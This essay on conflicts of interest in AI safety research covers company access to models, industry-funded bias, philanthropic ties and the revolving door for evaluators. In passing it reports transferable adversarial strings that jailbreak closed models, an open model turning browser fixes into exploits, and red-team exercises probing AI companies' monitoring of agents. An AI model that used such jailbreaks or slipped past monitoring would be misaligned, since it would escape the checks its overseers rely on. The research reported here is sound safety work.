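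The result depends on what counts as clearly better. If the open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than its rival's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI says the real lag may be longer, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests, so they do worse on private ones, and because the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests could overstate the gap, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting firms, which may not run them well. In computer security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

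Patients waited a decade for the antipsychotic trial, but in AI even a one-year lag is long, because a company may have replaced the model by the time academics can study something comparable.

Finding a dangerous ability in an open-weight model is good evidence that stronger models have it too. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The best closed models could very likely do the same with their safeguards off. But a failure by GLM-5.3 doesn't show that stronger models would also fail, because a task it can't do may be easy for a model six months ahead of it.

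Research on how this kind of model works also carries over to closed models, though less reliably. Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of open models to find strings of odd text that made them answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023). The strings worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 most of the time but on Anthropic's Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. The researchers could use open models to find a weakness that many systems shared, but they had to test each closed model to learn how badly it was affected.

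Academics can't use open-weight models to check findings about a particular company's conduct, such as whether Anthropic's monitoring catches a misbehaving agent, how often OpenAI's models break rules inside OpenAI, or whether a company described its own tests fairly. Open-weight models also rarely come with their training data, checkpoints and logs, so researchers get the first three levels of access in the table but usually not the last two. Pythia includes checkpoints, but it is small and old.

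The best open-weight models are also too big for the typical academic's equipment. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, has about a trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, the weights take up about 500 gigabytes, while four A100 GPUs hold 320. A researcher can pay a hosting firm to run the model, but may then be limited to sending it questions and reading its answers.

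Academics also cannot count on a supply of open-weight models, because companies decide whether to publish weights and can change their minds. Alibaba released the weights of one of its Qwen3 models in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists its 2026 model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through an interface. An academic field that relied on open-weight models would depend on other companies, several of them Chinese, instead of on the frontier companies.

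### Public computers and company credits

Governments could reduce both kinds of dependence. The main American effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computing power and other AI resources. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre that will run a permanent version. That is a small sum compared with the $490 million that Grok 4 may have cost to train, though the award pays for an operations centre and not for chips.

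The permanent service is still being set up, and funding for ACCESS, an older programme that allocates time on research computers, is due to end in 2027. Public computing power has also tended to go to universities that already had the most. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of the users of such national resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

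Switzerland shows that a larger public investment can give researchers a good substitute for a frontier model, though not an equivalent. One respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues about a plan to give Swiss universities shared use of what turned out to be 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, these would need about four years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but 17 days for one the size of Kimi K2.5's, estimated at about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Swiss universities also trained their own large model, Apertus, and released it in September 2025 with its training data and checkpoints. Apertus is well behind the frontier, but it lets academics study, without any company's help, how training shapes a model.

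Companies also give academics free or cheap access. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that were open to academic or nonprofit researchers on 19 September 2026. Frontier companies ran six of them, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. Most of the company programmes offer user accounts or credits towards the cost of queries. In August, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted accounts for scientific research groups. Several of the programmes are for scientists who want to use AI in their own fields rather than for people who want to find problems with it.

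Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, expected the programmes to have many hidden requirements but found only three. But six of the ten programmes didn't state how long access would last, and seven didn't report whether recipients used it or what they achieved. The public terms of eight or nine didn't make clear that a researcher who received an award could start the intended work without further approval from a university.

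She also followed one award of 25 accounts at an American university, where staff had to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. The researcher sent a request and received an automatic ticket, but had no substantive reply after 18 days or by the time of publication. This was a single case, and Lavinda was herself the researcher. Her figures for the ten programmes come from two separate readings by AI models, which agreed on only half of the programmes about whether the path from award to use was clear. Still, her study identifies an obstacle within universities that has nothing to do with AI companies' wish to avoid scrutiny.

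The programmes' larger weakness is that they mostly provide more of the access researchers can already buy. Credits help academics who are short of money run more queries, but don't give them access to a model's weights or training history. The company also chooses which applicants receive credits, as Uber chose among economists. A researcher who loses the credits can still pay for the same queries, whereas Uber's data isn't available elsewhere to an economist who loses the company's goodwill.

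Academics can check findings about AI models already on sale more easily than their counterparts can check findings about drugs, because they can test a model within days, at modest cost and without recruiting patients. This makes them less dependent on the companies. But it doesn't help them study unreleased models or check claims about how a company trained a model and what the model does in-house. On those questions, their position is closest to that of finance researchers, who need private records and have reason to stay on good terms with whoever holds them. They are worse off than researchers studying fossil fuels, who can measure pollution in the air near a site, because they can't measure a training run from outside the company. More public computing power would make open-weight models more useful and let universities test more claims about training, but it would not give them access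 to the companies' records.

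## Does company money bias AI safety research as it biased drug trials?

A company that can't stop outsiders from testing its products can still pay for some of the tests. The best evidence on the effects of such funding comes from medicine, where researchers have run thousands of trials on similar questions about whether a treatment works, and most published trials list their funders.

### Sponsored drug trials

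Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other such studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

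Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the independent studies of a treatment were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be too. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often. The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

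The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. So those checks don't catch whatever tilts the results. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) lists some ways this can happen, such as comparing a new drug with an unsuitable dose of its rival, or publishing the same good result several times. Part of the gap may also be innocent, because a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail.

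Recent trials still tend to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than those for ordinary trials, because successful trials are more likely to become highly cited.

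### Gas money and university energy centres

There is much less evidence from energy. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* describes a search through about 14,000 articles on research funding, bias and conflicts of interest, only seven of which discussed fossil fuels.

The best-known study is *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022). It examined 26 university centres in the United States, Britain and Canada that write reports on energy policy, some of them with large donations from oil and gas companies. It scored 1,168,194 sentences using VADER, a program that rates how positive a text is from its words. Centres with heavy fossil-fuel funding wrote more positively when they mentioned natural gas, and were as positive about it as the gas industry's own trade association. Centres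 that depended less on such money were more positive about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas.

Jason Bordoff, who heads one of the fossil-funded centres, and Geoffrey Heal, his colleague at Columbia University, dispute this in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025). They point out that VADER rates the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. For example, it gave a high positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." They also found that about a third of the 1,556 "sentences" from Columbia's reports were really page headers, tables or jumbled text. VADER had rated 68% of the 1,556 as positive. When they asked ChatGPT specifically about attitudes to gas, it rated 24% as positive and 65% as neutral.

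They also object to the comparison itself, because Columbia's centre writes about geopolitics and energy markets, while many of the centres without fossil funding focus on climate change. A report on Russian pipelines will discuss gas differently from a report on emissions. In a shorter paper, *Comments on Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal add that, unlike with gas, the centres with less fossil funding were more favourable to oil.

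The complaint about VADER is less damaging than it seems. A crude tool misreads everybody's sentences, and it would create a false difference between the centres only if it misread one group's more favourably. Bordoff and Heal tried ChatGPT only on Columbia's reports, so they didn't show that the difference disappears with a better tool. The complaint about subject matter is more serious, because differences in subject matter could explain the whole result without any influence from donors. Almond, Du and Papp acknowledge that they have no causal evidence. Their study is a reason for suspicion, but much weaker evidence than the Cochrane review.

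### How honest researchers can produce a biased literature

Industrial selection, in which a company funds honest researchers whose methods suit its interests, could explain how sponsored trials pass the usual checks and still favour the sponsor. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses a medical disaster to develop the idea.

In the 1970s, the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs might prevent heart attacks, but he warned that the drugs could also make the problem worse. His group judged them by whether patients survived, which takes years to find out. Joel Morganroth, who was more enthusiastic, judged them by whether the irregular heartbeats stopped, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and arranged for him to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate such drugs. His measure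 gradually became the standard, even among researchers without company money. Robert Winkle had started out with views similar to Morganroth's, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he noticed a potential for deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously.

In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him, and several researchers with company funding helped lead the trial.

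Some readers might still suspect that the money had unconsciously affected these researchers. To rule that out, Holman and Bruner built a computer model of scientists whom money cannot influence. It works as follows:

1. Twenty scientists choose between two options, such as giving patients a drug or leaving them untreated. Patients actually do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it.
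2. In each round, every scientist tests the option that looks better to them. They then revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. The scientists use different methods, so some of them overestimate the drug and others underestimate it. A company pays for extra tests by anyone whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin.
4. Now and then a scientist leaves. The replacement learns a method from one of the others, and the more tests a scientist runs, the more likely the newcomer is to learn from them.

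The company's money therefore produces more evidence from the method whose results favor it and trains more people to use that method. Even small amounts of funding made the group of scientists significantly less likely to settle on the better option. Funding had no such effect when all the scientists used the same method, because the company then had no methods to choose between.

As a simpler example, suppose researchers are looking for a hazard in AI models. At first, half of their studies use a thorough method that finds it 60% of the time, and half use a quick method that finds it 20% of the time. Companies fund the quick studies, so the number of quick studies doubles relative to the number of thorough ones in every round.

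| Round | Thorough studies : quick studies | Share of all studies that find the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 : 1 | (0.6 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 40% |
| 1 | 1 : 2 | (0.6 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 33% |
| 2 | 1 : 4 | (0.6 + 0.8) ÷ 5 = 28% |
| 3 | 1 : 8 | (0.6 + 1.6) ÷ 9 = 24% |

Nobody has cheated and the models are no safer, but someone who counted the studies would think the hazard was becoming rarer. Sorting the studies by method would still give 60% for one method and 20% for the other. These numbers are invented, and real funding would rarely keep doubling a group's output.

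One less realistic feature of Holman and Bruner's model is that the company knows from the start how each scientist's method will turn out. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto therefore built a version in which the company has to learn this from results as they come in. The company could still move the scientists towards the wrong answer, and this was easier when their methods were more varied.

AI safety research has the conditions for industrial selection. Its methods vary widely, from sending a model questions to altering its internal calculations, and a company can raise a researcher's output with free access, computing credits or cash. It is less clear which results a company would select for. A drug company wants findings that its drug works, and an AI company might similarly want findings that its model is safe. But *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about philosophers with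 AI industry funding, suggests that research on existential risk may also serve the companies by making their technology look historically powerful. This makes the bias harder to measure, because a reviewer would first have to decide which findings count as favourable.

### Counting company ties

AI safety research seems to have no equivalent of the Cochrane review. Researchers have instead counted how many academics have ties to technology companies, which shows that companies have an opportunity to influence research but not whether they have changed any findings.

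*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), first circulated in 2020, is the best-known count of computer science professors with funding from large technology companies, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It covered professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among those whose funding could be determined, 52% had received grants or awards directly from the companies. Including past jobs at the companies and company money for graduate study raised the figure to 84%. Among professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics, the figures were 58% and 97%.

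These percentages leave out everyone whose funding was unknown. If none of those people had any ties, the figures for the ethics group would fall to 39% and 65%. The broader definition also counts an internship decades ago the same as a current grant. The four universities are among the richest in the field, so Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying the figures to academics in general.

The nearest recent measurement is of social media research, not AI safety. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years. Nearly half of the articles (49%) had at least one such author,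 but a reader could find an industry tie in only 20% of the articles. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that should have been disclosed.

Only 21% of the authors had any ties to companies, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. These authors tended to be the field's most prominent researchers, and some of them also judged other people's work. Editors with recent ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor. If anonymous reviewers had ties as often as the few named reviewers did, industry had some link to the writing or evaluation of about 80% of the articles.

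Industrial selection would produce a pattern like this, in which a small group of favoured researchers becomes influential. The choice of subjects also fits, because company ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. A company would presumably prefer research on its users' mistakes to research on faults in its design. But the pattern could also arise because companies seek out scientists who are already prominent, and because people who study users may have more need of company data. A tie can also be as slight as one paper written with a Google employee, so the 49% doesn't mean that companies paid for half of the research.

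A similar count would be hard to make for AI safety, because much of the field publishes on websites and forums where no editor asks about competing interests.

### Who pays for AI safety research outside the companies

Much of the money for outside research comes from philanthropy, and one funder is far larger than the rest. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay, estimates that Coefficient Giving has supplied 30% to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding. The essay is less reliable on the dollar amount. It gives $336 million first as the organisation's spending on AI safety since 2017, and later as its spending on all causes since 2011. The later version is hard to reconcile with the essay's own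 report that Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026 alone.

Other donors include Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Governments also fund research, sometimes jointly with private donors. The US National Science Foundation, for example, ran its AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy. Companies make grants too, in addition to offering academics credits.

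Outside groups are fragile because they have so few large donors that one donor's decision can matter a great deal. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the revenue of Redwood, the research group that helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that its donors lost interest, because an American charity often records a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it.

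METR has tried to avoid this. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and according to the same essay, it has sought donors besides Coefficient Giving, including the Pew Charitable Trusts.

### Does philanthropy remove the conflict?

In a sponsored drug trial, the company that sells the drug also chooses the researcher. Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI models, so a researcher funded entirely by its grants avoids the most direct form of this conflict of interest.

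Philanthropy still involves selection, though, because every donor has to choose whom to fund. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* makes this point about the Mellon Foundation, a major funder of the humanities. Academics have described twisting their research to fit its commitment to social justice. Similarly, a donor who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe will tend to fund people who study catastrophes. This may bias the field, but there is no obvious reason the bias would always favour the companies.

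Independent funding can strengthen a bias that companies started. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model and had it support the most productive scientists. This made the bias worse, because company money had already made scientists whose methods favored the company more productive. The scientists as a group did better if the funder ignored any work that a company had paid for. In AI, a foundation that judges applicants by their publications might likewise reward researchers who had received computing power or early access to models from companies. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a funder could identify company-funded work accurately, because researchers disclose their funding so poorly. In their own model, giving out some money at random seemed to counteract the bias, though a real foundation would have to accept funding some weak projects.

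### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Critics also argue that the donors are not independent of the companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had published an open letter calling for evaluators who work inside AI companies to be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman traced a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the organisations evaluating those companies. He asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators worked on pollution.

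*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Anthropic consistently comes first in those ratings, but this doesn't show whether Tallinn's money biased them, because Anthropic would also come first if it were the most careful company. SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is evidence against favouritism.

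Coefficient Giving also has a personal connection to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that these ties had affected any grant.

Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, as Moskovitz reportedly has. This is a good answer to the charge that donors profit personally, but it doesn't fully answer the charge about the evaluators, because a charity that keeps Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. An evaluator funded by such a charity could in principle shrink its own future budget by publishing something damaging to Anthropic. The effect of any one report would probably be tiny, and the charity could remove the conflict by selling the shares.

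The sums may become much larger. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates the pledge at up to $37.8 billion, based on reported ownership stakes. The founders named no recipients, but they have long-standing links to the donors who already support AI safety research. If even a small part of the money went to the field, funding for people who study Anthropic's models could come to depend on the value of Anthropic's shares.

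The large donors have conceded part of the criticism. In its post "AI safety and security need more funders", Coefficient Giving accepts that the field relies too heavily on too few sources of money. More funders would help less if their money also came from AI shares.

Bak-Coleman shows that the links exist, but not that any evaluator has softened a finding because of them. There is some evidence that they haven't, such as METR's initial judgement that Anthropic's February risk report didn't support its own conclusion. His main argument is about whether the public can trust the evaluators, and for this he uses METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all about a conflict of interest would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders probably would, at least until they had seen the evaluator criticise the company.

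### What medical disclosure rules would reveal

Medicine deals with such conflicts mainly by making people disclose them. Leading medical journals ask authors to list their grants, consulting fees and shares from the previous three years. American law also requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors. These reports appear in a public database, so readers can compare what a doctor declared with what the companies say they paid.

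The same rules would reveal a good deal about AI safety research. Authors would have to declare company grants, consulting work, any shares they own and probably free credits. A public database of company payments would help even more, because many authors in the social media study wrongly declared that they had nothing to disclose. For the editors in that study, public grant records alone revealed only 14% of the years of company funding found when their CVs were also included.

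But medical disclosure rules would not reveal the conflict that worries Bak-Coleman. An AI researcher with a foundation grant would name the foundation, and would not have to say which companies the foundation or its donors had invested in. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* claims that in medicine an arrangement like SaferAI's would trigger mandatory disclosure. That is only partly true, because the usual forms cover the author's interests and not the funder's. AI safety research would need an additional rule requiring foundations to publish their own and their main donors' holdings in AI companies.

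Disclosure also does little about industrial selection. Even if every researcher in Holman and Bruner's model declared every grant, the group would still drift towards the company's preferred answer. Readers who see a disclosed grant know to be careful with that study, but they can't tell which studies are missing because nobody paid for them.

Drug trials are a good precedent for the tests that AI companies run or commission on their own models, because in both cases the seller pays for the evidence. They are a poorer precedent for outside research, where philanthropy weakens the direct link between the sponsor and the result. Outside research is more like the work of university energy centres, which receive general gifts from people with a stake in the subject and rarely a contract for a particular study. The energy evidence is too weak to show how much bias such gifts produce, and the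 bias would be harder to detect in AI, since a donor's stake may be in shareholdings that the donor's name doesn't reveal. Industrial selection applies to AI at least as much as to drugs, because companies can give the researchers they favour access and computing power even where they give no money.

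## Does the pull of company jobs weaken independent judgement?

An evaluator who takes no money from AI companies may still hope to work for one later. Governments have the same worry about the revolving door, in which officials leave to join the firms they used to oversee. In Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, Celia Ford argues that the prospect of a company job could influence AI experts even if they never change jobs, as long as they think they have a good chance of an offer.

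### Two accounts of the revolving door

On the familiar account, an official who wants a job at a bank goes easy on banks, and one of them later gives the official a job in return. On the rival account, a tough, knowledgeable examiner has more to offer banks than a lenient one, because banks want people who understand the rules and can spot trouble before the government does. This incentive could also do harm, because officials might come to favour complicated rules that only people like themselves can follow.

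In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) tested which account better fits American bank regulators. They used CVs from a professional networking site to trace the moves into and out of regulation, over about 25 years, of 34,064 people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, another federal bank regulator or a state banking department. They measured strictness by the most severe enforcement actions in each state and year, such as cease-and-desist orders and the suspension of a bank's deposit insurance.

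Lucca and colleagues found that more people both joined and left bank regulators during crackdowns, though departures rose less. This fits an account they call "regulatory schooling", in which banks reward expertise, so more people join the regulators during a crackdown to learn the rules and more leave to sell what they have learned. If banks rewarded leniency instead, fewer officials should leave for banks during a crackdown. Lucca and colleagues also cite Agarwal and colleagues, who found that more state supervisors left for the private sector when they had given banks harsher ratings.

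These are totals for whole states, so they can't rule out that a particular examiner did a favour for a particular bank. Lucca and colleagues admit this and call their evidence somewhat naive. A crackdown also creates demand for former officials, since a bank in trouble needs help with its regulator, and such a bank might hire strict and lenient officials alike. Lucca and colleagues also mention an older study with contrary evidence, Cohen (1986), which found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who later took industry jobs voted more often for the industry in their final year.

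Drug reviewers also move to the companies whose products they judged. In *Future jobs of US Food and Drug Administration's hematology-oncology medical reviewers*, Bien and Prasad (2016) looked up the later jobs of 55 doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. Bien and Prasad didn't compare those 15 reviewers' decisions with their colleagues' decisions, so the figures fit either account.

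### How AI jobs differ

An AI evaluator with a reputation for being difficult would lose access to a much larger share of the available jobs than a bank examiner would. An American bank examiner can look for work at several thousand banks and will have examined very few of them. Someone who specialises in frontier model safety has a handful of possible employers at the frontier, and may well have assessed most of them.

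AI companies also pay far more than universities. Ford gives median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000 for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics, and reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. In September 2025, Anthropic advertised a post studying whether AI models have interests that matter morally, at $315,000 to $340,000 a year, according to Observer's *Anthropic Is Hiring Researchers to Study A.I. Consciousness and Welfare* (2025). These figures exclude the shares that company staff often receive.

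New researchers had moved towards industry well before these offers. Drawing on a survey of North American universities, Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that about 71% of new AI doctorates took industry jobs in 2022 and 20% took academic ones. In 2011 both shares were about 41%. Industry here means any company, so the figures don't show how many people went to frontier companies or into safety research.

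Shares tie people to a company more closely than a salary does. An employee who holds them gains when the company's value rises and could lose a great deal if their findings delayed a model. Shares can also tie people to a company after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported on it.

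To see what large pay does to an evaluator's incentives, suppose that a company job would be worth an extra $200,000 a year for four years, or $800,000 in all, and that the evaluator has a 30% chance of getting it. If a harsh report would cut that chance to 20%, writing it has an expected cost of

(0.30 − 0.20) × $800,000 = $80,000.

If the company admires rigour and the same report would raise the chance to 40%, the evaluator's expected gain is $80,000 instead. These numbers are invented, but they show that higher pay raises the stakes in both cases without determining whether people become more lenient or more strict.

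Whether the pull of company jobs weakens an evaluator's judgement probably depends on what the evaluator finds. Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In October, METR reported that one of its employees had carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood. A company can fix such weaknesses and benefits from hearing about them, so finding them helps an evaluator who wants a job there. A finding that the company should delay a profitable model is much less welcome. The banking evidence is therefore more reassuring about technical testing than about the judgements that could cost a company the most.

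### Models and computing power as part of the offer

A job at a frontier company also offers things that researchers can't buy elsewhere. The forum essay *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* lists several kinds of research that benefit from working inside a company. One is deliberately building models with a dangerous trait to test safety techniques on them. Another looks for ways people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. The essay adds that research on the internal workings of models increasingly needs a lot of computing power.

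Chandar and Frazier (2026) write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that company staff use models months ahead of anything the public has. Citing OpenAI, they report that the median researcher there now gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. An academic who stays outside therefore falls behind in both knowledge of the newest models and speed of work.

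AI researchers may be drawn to a company because it is the only place where they can answer the question they care about, and this applies just as much to people who are indifferent to money. Drug reviewers don't have to join a company to see the trial data, because the FDA already holds it.

Outside groups can only partly offset the pull of company jobs by paying more. METR advertises base salaries that compete with those at top AI companies, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But as a nonprofit it can't offer its staff shares, and it has no frontier model of its own for them to study.

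### Job talks in the middle of an assessment

One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was in talks with the company about a job. Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed this out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, citing METR's own disclosures. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation was working for the company at the same time. METR accurately answered no, because the question doesn't cover job talks.

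The conflict matters more because the team was small. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people, so one full-time member would have done about 40% of the work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, in what KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* described as possibly the biggest such sale ever. Shares that come with a job are worth more to an employee who can soon sell them.

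The evidence also left a lot of room for judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. An evaluator who leaned slightly towards the company could have chosen the more favourable interpretation each time without saying anything false or even noticing the bias.

One evaluator's disclosed job talks gave them a reason to be lenient, but there is no evidence that this weakened METR's judgement. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, which a team trying to please its host would be unlikely to do. Yet that conclusion is weak evidence of independence, since Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, as KSL reported. To detect a bias, someone would have to know what the team would have concluded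 without that evaluator. Outsiders can't work that out, because the redactions removed most of the evidence they would need.

Teams could make their disclosures more informative with little extra work. If each member wrote down an estimate before discussing it with the others, the team could publish the results with and without the member who had a conflict of interest. Readers would then have some idea of how much that member's judgement affected the results, though not of how much that member influenced the choice of evidence.

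Bak-Coleman gives two more cases of people who had worked for a company before assessing its models. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, and the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credits him for work on evaluations and infrastructure. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his time at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of persuasive AI and contributed to the safety report on its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a study for Transluce, a research group, on how AI models behave towards people with mental health problems. GPT-4o was one of the models the study evaluated.

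Both men's pasts were public, and Bak-Coleman could link to the men's own websites for them. But readers of an evaluation shouldn't have to look up the evaluators' biographies. *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, which would cover both cases.

The bias from a past job is harder to predict than the bias from a possible future one. Former employees may feel loyal to old colleagues or still own shares in the company, but those who left because they disliked what they saw there could be too harsh. Disclosing employment dates and any remaining shares would help readers judge, but few readers could learn how a person felt about an old employer.

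### Moves in the other direction

Many of the best-known recent moves have been into companies. In June 2026, Ford listed three economists, Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas, who had left academic jobs for Google DeepMind or the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. Two philosophers, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin, had also joined Google DeepMind. Ford concedes that academics have bad incentives too, and that people at companies are still surprisingly open, even about their employers' faults. But she still expects some subjects to be off limits to company staff.

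Other people have left AI companies or refused to join them. In September 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind, both to join METR. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was a researcher at OpenAI until 2022. Also in September 2026, Chandar and Frazier, who are at Stanford and the University of Texas, explained why they had decided against working for the companies. They fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI if professors and students keep leaving universities, as many of their friends and colleagues have done.

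These cases show that people can resist the pull, but not how strong it is for the average researcher, because people who turn down an offer on principle are more likely to write an article about it than people who accept one.

Scarcity also gives researchers some power over the companies. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public criticism has worked partly because companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. A bank can replace a compliance officer fairly easily, but a frontier company may not be able to replace a leading safety researcher as easily, so it has a reason to put up with some awkward questions. This protects sought-after researchers much better than junior ones.

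Barring former insiders from evaluation would remove much of the conflict of interest, but it would also exclude some of the people best able to do the work. An outsider who reviews a frontier company has to know which records to ask for, which internal tests staff take seriously and where a training run tends to go wrong. Very little of this is in published research, but somebody who recently worked on a frontier training run will know much of it. Outsiders could learn the same things by spending enough time inside a company, but only if the company agrees.

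### Would cooling-off periods work?

Governments often impose a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for the firms they oversaw. In the United States, a bank's senior examiner must usually wait a year before taking a job at that bank. Sheila Bair, who led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the financial crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on such moves, according to PBS. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for AI auditors, both before they join a company they audited and before they audit a former employer. One of its many listed authors, Dean Ball, joined OpenAI about five months after the paper came out. The rule would not have applied to him because he wasn't an auditor, but his move shows how closely AI companies are connected to the people who write about auditing them.

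The American banking rule is bearable because it closes off only one bank out of thousands. A similar rule for METR's Frontier Risk Report would bar anyone who had led that work from most of the frontier companies. Many good candidates would presumably skip evaluation and go straight to a company. Bank regulators already struggle to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, but only 64% of those who started two decades later did, and the better educated left sooner. They warned that limits on movement between regulators and banks could make this worse, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*.

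A one-year wait would also leave most of the temptation in place. In the earlier example, it would remove one of the four years of extra pay, reducing the amount at stake from $80,000 to $60,000. A ban long enough to remove the temptation entirely would probably leave evaluators with nobody to hire.

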